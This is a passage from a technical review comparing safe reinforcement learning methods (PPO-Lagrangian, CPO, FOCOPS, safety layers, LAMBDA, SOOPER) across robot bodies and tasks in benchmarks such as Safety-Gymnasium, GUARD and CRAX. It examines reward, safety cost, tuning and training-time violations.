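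The choice of safety limit also affects how results compare across robots. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a modified Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 for Point on a Goal task, 50 for Car on a Button task and 200 for Doggo on a Button task. At a limit of 200, Doggo could spend a fifth of a 1,000-step episode doing something unsafe. Staying within that limit would not show that the method can meet Point's stricter limit on a harder body.

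### Safety-Gymnasium: more bodies and a more complicated result

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended these environments. They adjusted Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, and added a racing car and a four-legged Ant. They also added a Circle task, in which the robot earns reward for moving around a circle but incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary. They kept the limit of 25. For Ant and Doggo, they used neural networks with layers of 256 units instead of 64, so the algorithms were not quite identical on every body.

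The table below gives PPO-Lagrangian's results on the easier versions of three tasks, with reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's and cost as the average per episode.

| Robot | Circle reward | Circle cost | Goal reward | Goal cost | Button reward | Button cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.86 | 23 | 0.47 | 38 | 0.22 | 33 |
| Car | 0.81 | 21 | 0.43 | 10 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Racecar | 0.83 | 48 | 0.26 | 13 | −0.01 | 49 |
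| Ant | 0.79 | 64 | 0.26 | 24 | 0.09 | 22 |
| Doggo | 0.77 | 12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

With PPO-Lagrangian, Doggo kept 77% of PPO's reward on Circle and stayed well within the limit, so the algorithm can train a quadruped to walk safely. On Goal, it kept only 5% of PPO's reward. The robot has to stay inside a boundary in Circle but find a way around hazards in Goal, and Button adds moving objects and wrong buttons.

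The task affected reward more than the body did. Every robot kept at least 77% of PPO's reward on Circle, and none kept more than 22% on Button. Point and Car have the same number of inputs, yet Point kept 22% on Button and Car kept 1%. The body also affected safety, even on Circle, where Racecar and Ant exceeded the safety limit and the other three robots did not.

CPO's behavior on Doggo was almost the reverse of what Ray and colleagues had found. CPO met the limit in five of the six Doggo environments that the two benchmarks share, but in three of those five it earned less than 1% of PPO's reward. Its best safe result on Goal was 30% of PPO's reward at a cost of 12. The later experiments used different code, settings and simulation software, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

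### Speed limits, and the effect of the code

Ji and colleagues also trained six running and swimming robots under a speed limit. One was a humanoid with 17 inputs. When a single agent controlled it, PPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of PPO's reward and CPO kept 71%, and both methods met the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian therefore did better on the humanoid than on a button-pressing Point robot with only two inputs. A humanoid can obey a speed limit by running more slowly in the same direction, but a robot pressing buttons has to plan a route around moving objects.

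*On-Policy Algorithms*, the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library by some of the same researchers, shows the same pattern. It lists costs of 0.2 for CPO and 5.9 for PPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid. For Car on the easier Button task, the costs were 38 and 56, and the rewards were close to zero. OmniSafe trained all these algorithms for ten million steps, but it reports navigation results only for Point and Car. Its legged robots appear only in the speed-limit tasks, so these results cannot separate the effect of legs from that of an easier constraint.

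In the library's results, TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on the humanoid was 60, with a standard deviation of 117. Cost cannot be negative, so a spread that large means that some results were far worse than the average and many were much better. The average is therefore a poor guide to a single training run, which could easily produce a safe policy or a very unsafe one.

The implementation of an algorithm can affect results as much as the robot's body. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on the humanoid, all of which stayed within the cost limit. Their own earned 71% of PPO's reward, another group's earned 36%, and OpenAI's original code earned 5%. OpenAI's versions of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 7% and 5%. Someone who had used only OpenAI's code might have concluded that safe learning methods don't work on bodies with many inputs.

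### GUARD: nine robots and a target of zero

Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem in GUARD by building every algorithm on the same TRPO code, with networks of the same size. They designed eight robots for their test suite and also used Point in their experiments. Four of the eight have legs: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and Humanoid, and the four-legged Ant. The other four are a three-link Swimmer, a quadrotor drone, and two fixed-base arms, one with three joints and one with six.

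The four tasks are reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets and defending an area against intruders. The robot must avoid either eight stationary hazards or eight "ghosts", which move towards it. Nine robots, four tasks and two kinds of danger give 72 test suites. Zhao and colleagues ran 45 of them with two seeds each: all 36 with hazards, and the nine in which a robot reaches goals among ghosts. Most robots trained for six million steps, but Ant and Walker trained for thirty million.

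They tested seven constrained algorithms in three families. Three are Lagrangian or similar penalty methods, two are CPO and a close relative, and two correct individual actions. Of the last two, the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues here predicts how an action will change the cost. The unrolling safety layer learns to predict an action's total future cost, then adjusts the action in several small steps to lower that prediction.

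GUARD's target cost is zero, which is much stricter than a threshold of 25. On the goal task with hazards, unconstrained TRPO's average cost ranged from 1.7 to 23.9 across nine robots, so all nine would have counted as safe under a threshold of 25.

With a target of zero, a Lagrangian method's penalty weight also never falls, because costs can't be negative. The weight rises faster on robots with higher costs. Without a constraint, the two arms had costs of 24 and 15 on this task, and the four robots with legs had costs of 7 to 10. This may be one reason why the arms lost more of their reward under Lagrangian training.

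### Does safety get worse with more inputs?

Zhao and colleagues write that action-correcting methods work only on low-dimensional robots, and that CPO-based methods become less safe on high-dimensional ones. This seems to conflict with their report of "no discernible trend" in reward or cost across the families of methods when they arrange the robots by degrees of freedom.

The results for individual robots explain most of the conflict. The table below shows results on the goal task with hazards, each divided by unconstrained TRPO's result on the same robot. A cost of 0.34 means the method cut cost by 66%, and a cost above 1 means it made the robot less safe.

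| Robot (inputs) | Lagrangian reward | Lagrangian cost | Safety layer reward | Safety layer cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (2) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Swimmer (2) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Three-joint arm (3) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Drone (4) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Hopper (5) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
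| Six-joint arm (6) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid (6) | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Ant (8) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 5.77 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Walker (10) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The Lagrangian method's safety shows no trend with the number of inputs a robot has. The method removed the same share of the cost on Walker, which has ten inputs, as on Point, which has two. It did worst on Humanoid and Hopper, which are in the middle of the range.

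The safety layer removed more than half of the cost on every robot with up to four inputs, but no more than 6% on any robot with five or more. On Ant, it multiplied the cost by almost six. Among the robots with five or more inputs, its performance did not steadily worsen as the number of inputs rose, since it did much worse on Ant than on Walker, which has more inputs.

CPO's results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say that CPO has difficulty once complexity passes a certain threshold, but the number of inputs does not predict that threshold well. CPO reduced cost by only 7% on the three-joint arm, compared with 26% on Humanoid.

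The broad statements about high-dimensional robots draw on a separate comparison of only two bodies, Point and Ant, each tested with hazards and with ghosts. Ant is by far the safety layer's worst case. The safety layer does fail on the more complex robots in this task, even though there is no trend common to all the methods.

### Number of inputs or type of body?

The safety layer may have failed because of the robots' legs rather than their number of inputs. Four of the five robots with more than four inputs have legs, and none of the others do. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the layer's linear prediction, which becomes less accurate when a robot's motion is highly nonlinear, as Ant's is. Contact between a leg and the ground could make the prediction inaccurate regardless of the number of inputs.

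The two arms are a better comparison because both have a fixed base and differ mainly in their number of joints. On the goal task with hazards, the safety layer removed 98% of the cost on the three-joint arm and only 6% on the six-joint arm. It was also less effective on the six-joint arm in the tasks of pushing a ball, defending an area and reaching goals among ghosts. In the task of chasing targets, it removed about 80% of the cost on both arms. This is some evidence that more joints make the safety layer less reliable, but it comes from only two arms and two seeds.

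Zhao and colleagues conclude that methods that correct actions suit arms because they achieve both safety and reward. The unrolling safety layer fits that description on the three-joint arm, where it kept 79% of TRPO's reward and removed 64% of the cost. The original safety layer was safer but kept only 21% of the reward, compared with 30% for the Lagrangian method.

The Lagrangian method's weakness on arms also depends on the task. When the arms had to defend an area, it kept about 90% of TRPO's reward on each arm and removed at least 96% of the cost. The legged robots did poorly instead, with Ant's reward falling from 66 to −191 under the Lagrangian method and Walker's from 63 to −222.

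Some combinations of robot and task provide little evidence about safe learning because even TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm, had trouble with them. Its reward was −280 for Humanoid defending an area and only 0.04 for the three-joint arm pushing a ball. If TRPO cannot learn a task, a constrained version's low reward doesn't measure the constraint's effect.

Changing the type of hazard affects some bodies much more than others. When ghosts replaced the stationary hazards on the goal task, TRPO's cost rose by 50% on the three-joint arm and more than tripled on the six-joint arm. It rose by no more than 30% on any legged robot and fell slightly on Point. The arms' costs may have risen more because their bases are fixed, so they cannot move away from an approaching ghost.

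### Safe after training, but less safe during it

Most of these comparisons use the cost at the end of training. The order can change when the comparison includes the training itself.

On the three-joint arm's goal task, the safety layer finished training with a cost of 0.48 per episode, compared with 2.14 for the Lagrangian method. But over all six million training steps, it accumulated a total cost of about 69,000 (0.0115 per step), twice the Lagrangian method's total of about 34,000 (0.0057 per step).

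Zhao and colleagues started the two action-correcting methods with a warm-up, running unconstrained TRPO for the first third of training to collect the data these methods learn from. TRPO's cost rate on this arm was 0.0293. If the warm-up's cost rate was about the same as TRPO's average, it contributed roughly 0.0293/3 = 0.0098 to the overall rate, which is most of the safety layer's 0.0115. The same calculation for the drone gives 0.0004, which matches the safety layer's reported rate.

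The safety layer may therefore have protected the arm very well once it was working, but retraining it on another body would require another unprotected warm-up.

### Robots that share a name

Robots with the same name can have very different bodies in different benchmarks, so matching names is not a reliable way to combine results. Zhao and colleagues locked the arms of GUARD's Humanoid because they were interested in how it moved around. They describe it as having six inputs, but their detailed list contains eight motors, three at each hip and one at each knee. Ji and colleagues' humanoid has 17 motors. Success on GUARD's Humanoid therefore doesn't show that a method can coordinate arms and legs.

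Other robot names are just as unreliable. GUARD's Walker has ten inputs, while the two-legged walker in CRAX has six. Zhao and colleagues hold the height of their Walker's torso constant so it can't fall to the ground, which makes its good results with the Lagrangian method weak evidence about robots that have to balance. Their description gives Hopper five inputs, but their list of motors gives it six. Ant and Doggo are both quadrupeds, but GUARD's Ant has eight inputs and Doggo has twelve.

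Even a correct count of a robot's inputs leaves out much of what makes it hard to control safely. GUARD's drone has four inputs to Point's two, but the simulator balances gravity automatically when the drone's inputs are zero, so an agent that does nothing will hover, whereas a real quadrotor without thrust would fall. The drone also met few hazards, with a cost of only 1.7 per episode under unconstrained TRPO, so a safety method had much less danger to remove than on the arms.

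The number of control inputs also doesn't measure how much information the agent has to process. GUARD's six-joint arm has fewer control inputs than Ant but 97 body-sensor readings to Ant's 36. Each of the arm's joints also has sensors for detecting objects. If a safety method does worse on the arm, the cause could be the joints, the sensors or the shape of the space the arm moves in.

These differences would not change where the safety layer breaks down, because Humanoid and Hopper have more than four inputs by either count. They do make it risky to plot safety against degrees of freedom, especially across several benchmarks. For example, Humanoid would tie with the six-joint arm by one count and with Ant by the other.

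### What retraining cannot show

None of these experiments tested whether a policy trained on one robot transfers to another. In Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian kept roughly 80% of PPO's reward on the Circle task for all five robots, but each robot had its own separately trained policy.

Retraining also cannot isolate the effect of a robot's body unless everything else stays the same. The benchmarks changed training length, network size, sensors or the type of hazard along with the robot, often for practical reasons. For example, Doggo might never have learned to walk in the ten million steps that Point received.

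Tuning is another hidden difference. Ray and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both adjusted settings by hand, and Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on their settings. If a new body needs new settings, finding them takes more trials. The published cost rates cover only the reported training runs, so they leave out any accidents during earlier tuning trials, which would also count on a physical robot.

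A good result after retraining is weak evidence that the process could be repeated on hardware. On GUARD's goal task, Ant reached a low final cost of 2.8 per episode with the Lagrangian method, but only after thirty million steps at an average cost of 0.0056 per step, or 168,000 in total. A laboratory with one robot could not sustain that much damage, although the training can be repeated in simulation for every new body.

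## CRAX: a 2026 comparison of seven methods on eight tasks

CRAX, the benchmark that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, simulates thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on a graphics processor. It runs about 300,000 steps per second on a simple navigation task with the Point robot, compared with about 3,000 for Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. At those speeds, 500 million steps take 28 minutes to simulate instead of 46 hours, so researchers can train for longer and run more seeds.

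CRAX has eight robots with between 2 and 17 control inputs. Its main comparison covers eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, and the cost threshold was always 25 per episode.

Three of the tasks use the Point robot, which drives to goals, circles or pushes a block. A two-link arm reaches for targets among forbidden areas, and a two-legged walker follows a hazardous path. A humanoid runs under a speed limit in one task and moves under a low ceiling in another. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot with twelve inputs must walk forward while keeping certain feet off the ground, with two feet lifted at Level 1, three at Level 2 and four at Level 3.

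### The seven methods

Five of the seven methods use some form of penalty. PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight during training. PPO-PID also adjusts the weight, using both how far the cost has exceeded the limit and how fast it is changing. P3O applies a penalty only when it predicts that the new policy will exceed the limit. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out.

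CRPO, which has no penalty weight, trains the policy to increase reward when the cost is within the limit and to reduce the cost when it is not.

The seventh method, FOCOPS, comes from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. It starts from the same constrained update as CPO, but first works out what the ideal new policy would be if it could assign any probability to any action:

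new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A − λA_C)/τ)

Here A is the action's reward advantage, A_C is its cost advantage, λ is a penalty weight that rises when the cost exceeds the threshold, and τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the policy changes. Suppose τ = 1.5 and an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the action's probability by e^(2/1.5), or about 3.8, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 5, it multiplies the probability by about 0.26 before rescaling.

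FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, ignoring any state in which the network has already moved too far from the old one. Errors from limited samples remain, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this method avoids the errors CPO introduces by simplifying its equations and by approximating the inverse of a very large matrix.

### No method was best everywhere

Tomilin and colleagues count a method as safe on a combination if its average cost at the end of training is below 25. The safe method with the highest reward wins that combination. P3O won 8 of the 24 combinations and was safe in 71% of them. FOCOPS won 6 and was safe in 83%. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% but won only 2.

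The Level 1 results below give each method's reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, and its average cost per episode.

| Task and robot (inputs) | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | P3O reward | P3O cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (2) | 100 | 0.94 | 24.9 | 0.92 | 25.2 | 1.02 | 25.1 |
| Point Circle (2) | 45 | 0.71 | 25.3 | 0.76 | 29.0 | 0.70 | 32.5 |
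| Point Push (2) | 228 | 0.41 | 17.6 | 0.74 | 26.7 | 1.00 | 24.4 |
| Reacher Reach (2) | 85 | 0.49 | 23.9 | 0.48 | 24.6 | 0.73 | 24.6 |
| Walker Pathway (6) | 15 | 1.09 | 16.6 | 1.11 | 16.2 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| Spider Lift (12) | 60 | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Humanoid Velocity (17) | 1,153 | 0.45 | 12.0 | 0.30 | 19.3 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Humanoid Height (17) | 20 | 0.53 | 6.4 | 0.45 | 6.9 | 0.49 | 6.4 |

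FOCOPS did very well at driving to goals, pushing a block and reaching, but barely learned three of the four tasks with legged robots. Its low costs on those three tasks don't show that it learned to act safely. In Walker Pathway, falling ends the episode and adds a cost of 5 by default, so its average cost of 6.2 is what you would expect if the walker goes a short way and falls over. FOCOPS still counts as safe on this task because its average cost is well below the threshold of 25.

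### One robot for each task

The comparison can't show whether having many inputs causes FOCOPS to fail. Every robot with two inputs was driving or reaching, and every robot with six or more was walking, running or crouching, so the number of inputs, the legs or those particular tasks could have caused the failures.

The main comparison can't show how a robot's body affects the results, because each task runs on only one robot. It also leaves out three of the eight robots: the Ant, the one-legged Hopper and the flat two-dimensional runner. Some effects of the task are visible, because Point has three tasks and the humanoid has two. On the humanoid, FOCOPS kept 49% of PPO's reward in Height but only 4% in Velocity, so the body alone doesn't explain why FOCOPS failed at Velocity.

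On Spider Lift, FOCOPS earned 2% of PPO's reward. This could mean that it can't control a six-legged robot, or that it can't learn to walk with two feet in the air. To find out which, someone would have to run FOCOPS on the spider with a different task, or on a different robot with a lifting task.

CRAX's software already allows many of the missing tests:

| Task | Robot in the main comparison | Other robots the software supports |
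|---|---|---|
| Goal, Circle and Push | Point | Ant, Spider, Humanoid |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Ant, Hopper, Walker, two-dimensional runner |
| Pathway | Walker | Hopper, two-dimensional runner |
| Height | Humanoid | None |
| Reach | Two-link arm | None |
| Lift | Spider | None |

These make 23 combinations of robot and task, and the main comparison used eight of them. A crossed design would run several robots on each of several tasks, as Zhao and colleagues did in GUARD. The obvious crossed design in CRAX would run Point, Ant, Spider and Humanoid on each of Goal, Circle and Push, for twelve combinations.

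Suppose a method keeps 90% of PPO's reward when Point drives to goals, 70% when Point pushes a block, and 60% when the spider walks to goals. Changing the task lowers the share by 20 points, and changing the body lowers it by 30. If the two losses add up, the spider should keep about 40% when it pushes a block. If it keeps only 10%, the other 30 points come from the combination, perhaps because the spider's legs get caught on the block. A researcher needs all four results to distinguish these cases, because with only the 90% and 10% results, the whole difference could be due to the body or the task.

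The crossed study of twelve combinations would take 960 training runs at one level of difficulty, with ten seeds for each of the seven methods and unconstrained PPO. That is half the 1,920 runs that the 24 combinations in the main comparison take on the same basis. The study would not fully explain the Spider Lift results, because only the spider has a lifting task, but it would show whether FOCOPS can control the spider at all. Researchers could then write a lifting task for the Ant, such as walking with one foot off the ground.

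### The same comparison on three humanoids

Earlier results give another reason not to attribute the results to the robot's body. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on a humanoid under a speed limit, where FOCOPS earned 4,530 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 471. Both stayed within the cost limit. They wrote that FOCOPS did particularly well on the harder robots, while PPO-Lagrangian's performance deteriorated drastically. But in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 228 on Humanoid Velocity and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443.

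The two methods earned nearly the same reward in the OmniSafe results, 6,489 for FOCOPS and 6,624 for PPO-Lagrangian. Ratios are more informative than raw rewards across the three studies, because the speed limits, training lengths and reward scales differ. FOCOPS earned 9.6 times as much as PPO-Lagrangian in the first study, 0.09 times as much in CRAX, and 0.98 times as much in OmniSafe. The ratio varies by a factor of about a hundred, even though the studies used nominally the same kind of robot and rule.

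P3O shows a similar reversal on a much simpler robot. It earned 33.6 on CRAX's easiest Point Goal task, close to unconstrained PPO's 36.6. In OmniSafe's version of Point Goal, it earned 1.6 while PPO earned 25.4. CRAX's version has a different layout, and P3O trained on it for fifty times as long, so either difference could explain the reversal.

Software errors could be the cause, though researchers have checked for them. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported testing the algorithms in *OmniSafe* for consistency with the original papers. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant under the same speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe's code for the latter. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost stayed around 25, although training in CRAX took about half as many steps. These similar results make an error in PPO-Lagrangian less likely, but they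 come from one robot and are little evidence about FOCOPS on a humanoid.

### Where the threshold has no effect

Unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost threshold on two of the eight tasks at Level 1, with costs of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. It also did so on Walker Pathway at Level 2, with a cost of 21.8. The constraints in these three settings therefore don't test a safety method, since a robot can ignore them without breaking them.

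This inflates the safety percentages. PPO-Sauté was safe in only six of the 24 combinations, and in three of those six a method with no safety component was also safe. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned just over half of PPO's reward, even though PPO also satisfied the safety limit.

The threshold of 25 is also much stricter for some robots than others, because episodes differ in length. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps in Humanoid Velocity and 200 in Reacher Reach. If each unsafe step adds 1 toward the threshold, the humanoid can break the speed limit in one step out of 80, while the arm can be in a forbidden area in one step out of eight.

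Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each on every task they tried. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased reward. So a method's reward relative to others may depend on which limit the experimenters chose.

### One setting reorders the methods

CRAX's default training settings come from Brax, a simulation library whose designers tuned them for robot movement tasks without safety constraints. To find out how much this mattered, Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds per setting.

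The clip range, a standard PPO setting, had a very large effect. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once an update has raised or lowered it by a set percentage, which is 30% at the default setting of 0.3 and 10% at 0.1. The table below shows rewards on Point Push after 300 million steps.

| Settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
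| Clip range of 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Does not use it |
| More random actions (entropy bonus of 0.02) | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| No bonus for random actions | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |

With the default settings, FOCOPS was clearly the best of the four. When the three PPO-based methods used a smaller clip range, they all overtook it, with costs still within one point of the threshold. On the arm's reaching task, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38.0 to 108.7, almost matching FOCOPS's 112.9. On Point Goal, it put all three methods slightly ahead of FOCOPS. Much of FOCOPS's advantage on these tasks therefore came from its competitors' poor default clip range. FOCOPS might also improve with tuning, since a smaller τ raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2 in a longer set of runs.

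Unconstrained PPO probably underperformed too. Removing a constraint can't lower the best reward a robot could achieve, because every safe policy is still available. Yet on Point Goal at Level 2, PPO earned 30.0 with no constraint, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 while satisfying one. PPO must have been far from the best policy, so dividing by its reward is an unreliable way to measure how much a safety constraint reduces reward.

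For most methods, these settings affected costs much less than rewards. PPO-Sauté was the exception. On Point Goal, setting its discount factor for the remaining safety budget to 0.95 gave a cost of 99.8, four times the limit, while 0.999 gave a cost of 0.2 and a reward slightly below zero.

All three tasks in this study used robots with two inputs. It's unclear whether costs would be as stable, or a smaller clip range would help as much, on a humanoid with seventeen inputs.

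### Few seeds and narrow margins

CRAX also tested how the number of seeds affects precision. The confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, because two runs give very little information about how much runs usually vary, and about 22% with five. GUARD used two seeds and Safety Gym used three, so modest differences between robots in their results could easily be due to chance. Even with five seeds, a 10% difference in reward is weak evidence that one method is better.

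Many of the wins in CRAX were by smaller margins. At Level 3 of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-PID won with a reward of 903, but three other safe methods were within 7% of that. At Level 3 of Spider Lift, no safe method earned a reward above 0.1. It is not clear that the spider can walk safely with only its two middle feet allowed on the ground.

The sharp cutoff at 25 also makes some results arbitrary. Penalty methods with an adjustable weight tend to push the cost towards the threshold, where it can settle slightly above or below. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had the highest reward but failed with a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian won with a cost of 24.9 and a reward 8% lower.

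Raising the cutoff by 5%, to 26.25, would increase P3O's safety rate from 71% to 79%, FOCOPS's from 83% to 92%, and PPO-Lagrangian's from 96% to 100%. These three would stay in the same order, but FOCOPS would win Point Goal.

### Safe at the end, over the limit on the way

The wins and safety percentages describe only the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the excess cost of four methods on Humanoid Velocity, and three of them went over the limit during training. All four would still count as equally safe by these measures.

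Small excesses add up over the long training runs. If every episode lasts 2,000 steps, a run of 500 million steps has 250,000 episodes, and a threshold of 25 per episode permits 6.25 million steps above the speed limit. Exceeding the threshold by an average of 10%, or 2.5 steps per episode, adds another 625,000.

### Training in stages

Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of reusing earlier learning. In the curriculum test, an agent trained on easier levels before harder ones. In the transfer test, it first learned the task without a safety constraint and then continued training with one. The robot stayed the same throughout both tests, so they provide no evidence about transfer between bodies. The transfer test resembles Ray and colleagues' proposal to change only the safety requirements, except that the agent starts with none.

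Neither approach improved on direct training on the task where the Point robot drives to goals. The curriculum helped on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. It also helped every method except PPO-PID on the arm's reaching task.

Training without the constraint first helped only on Walker Pathway. Walkers that trained with the constraint from the start were too cautious and stayed well below the safety threshold, while those that learned to walk first came closer to it and earned more reward. When the arm first learned to reach without the constraint, every method except FOCOPS left it over the threshold, which suggests that unsafe habits were hard to unlearn. Even where this approach works, the agent has no protection during the first stage, so it could not make learning safe on a physical robot.

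## Violations during learning: model-based methods, prior policies and recovery controllers

Methods such as PPO discard each batch of experience after learning from it. As the policy becomes safer, new batches contain fewer collisions, so the agent has less evidence about what causes them. If a later update steers the robot back towards an obstacle, the agent has to hit it again to relearn that it should avoid it. This is why Ray and colleagues favored methods with a memory or a model of the world.

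An agent can learn from the same collision many times by storing its experience, and it can use a model of its environment to predict collisions without experiencing them. Later researchers also gave the agent a cautious backup policy or a controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall. Many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so they cannot show whether these methods prevent accidents during training.

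### Pessimistic planning in a learned model

In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) presented LAMBDA, a method that learns mostly from simulated experience. After each real episode, it repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Train a model on stored camera images, actions, rewards and costs, so that it predicts what follows each action.
2. Draw five slightly different versions of the model, all plausible given the data.
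3. In each version, simulate the current policy for 15 steps and estimate the reward and cost after that.
4. Take the highest reward and the highest cost among the five versions, and use them in a Lagrangian update of the policy.

Between one real episode of 1,000 steps and the next, the program simulates about 12 million steps.

The optimistic reward encourages the robot to explore, and the pessimistic cost limits that exploration. Suppose the five versions predict costs of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 31 for a policy, and the limit is 25. The average is 15.2, but LAMBDA uses 31 and treats the policy as unsafe. As the robot gathers data, the five predictions should converge, which makes the cost estimate less pessimistic.

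This protection depends on the versions disagreeing wherever they might be wrong. If a walking robot has never tripped on a vase, all five versions could wrongly predict that it will stay upright. The method assumes that one of the plausible models describes the world correctly. It also starts without a model, so the robot gathers its first data by acting randomly or the designer supplies existing data.

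*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added planning at every step. The program simulates many action sequences in the learned model. If enough of them stay under the cost limit, it favors the safe ones with the highest reward; otherwise, it favors those with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the favored ones, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action. One version reached nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

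Planning of this kind gets harder when a robot has more control inputs. A plan of 15 steps contains 30 numbers for the Point robot but 180 for Doggo, so the same number of random plans covers far less of what Doggo could do. SafeDreamer reduces this problem by adding plans from a learned policy to the random ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on each task separately, which took substantial resources.

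### Has a later method solved the quadruped tasks?

Ray and colleagues trained Doggo for 100 million steps in the original Safety Gym experiments, and the constrained algorithms either kept it safe but almost motionless or let it move and break the limit. LAMBDA did better on one of Doggo's six constrained environments, the easier version of the Goal task. After two million steps, Doggo averaged a reward of 5.9 and a cost of 11.4, well within the limit of 25. By then, CPO and the two Lagrangian methods had negative rewards and exceeded the limit.

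With LAMBDA, Doggo also learned to walk using only first-person camera images, without readings of its joint angles. The experiments used five seeds. At the reported speed, training for two million steps would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

As and colleagues describe the task as solved, which is fair if solving it means walking to goals within the cost limit. The claim is less convincing as a measure of skill, because the unconstrained algorithms in Safety Gym earned several times as much reward on this task, though after much longer training. LAMBDA also earned more reward on Doggo without the constraint, whereas on most other tasks the constraint made little difference.

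The learning was not safe either. Doggo's cost rate over training was 0.046, nearly twice the target of 0.025, or about 92,000 unsafe steps. That is still far fewer than the 2.5 million allowed at the target rate over 100 million steps. Whether 92,000 is acceptable depends on the robot. As and colleagues list safety during learning as an open question.

*ActSafe*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, came closer to answering it. In its Doggo experiment, the robot stayed safe during learning, earned moderately less reward than with LAMBDA, and did better than with CPO. This is evidence that a quadruped can learn a constrained task without breaking its limit during training, although it gives up some reward. The result is much narrower than solving all six environments, which also involve pressing buttons and pushing boxes.

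LAMBDA failed to learn box pushing even on the simple Point robot, earning a reward of only 0.3, because the box blocked the camera's view of the goal. When the box was made partly transparent, the robot learned the task safely. The same method could therefore handle a twelve-input body on one task and fail with a two-input body on another.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that uses a cautious backup policy called the prior policy. This policy is already safe but not very good at the task. SOOPER switches to it when the episode's estimated total cost reaches the limit. The estimate assumes that the prior policy controls the robot after the proposed action.

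The cost estimate also includes an allowance for uncertainty, which depends on how much the predictions of a group of neural networks differ. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If the networks predict a further cost of 3 and the allowance is 2, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. In a less familiar place, the same prediction might have an allowance of 4. The total would then be 11, and the prior policy would take over.

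SOOPER improves its policy in simulated episodes that end when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there, so it learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely collect more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations helps it gather data that reduces the allowance.

The main simulated experiments used five tasks and five seeds. The robots were a cart balancing a pole (one input), the Point robot and a race car (two each), a two-legged walker (six) and a humanoid (21). SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and achieved at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed safe.

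The large bodies had fairly mild constraints. The humanoid had to keep its joint positions within limits, and the walker had to limit its joint speeds. Neither constraint covered falls, so satisfying them doesn't show that a humanoid can learn to walk without falling.

The experiments did test a small change of body. The researchers trained each prior policy with somewhat different physics from the robot that used it. They varied torso length and motor strength for the walker, and friction and hip motor strength for the humanoid. The race car's prior policy came from a simpler model that ignored the forces between tires and ground. Each robot kept the same joints and inputs.

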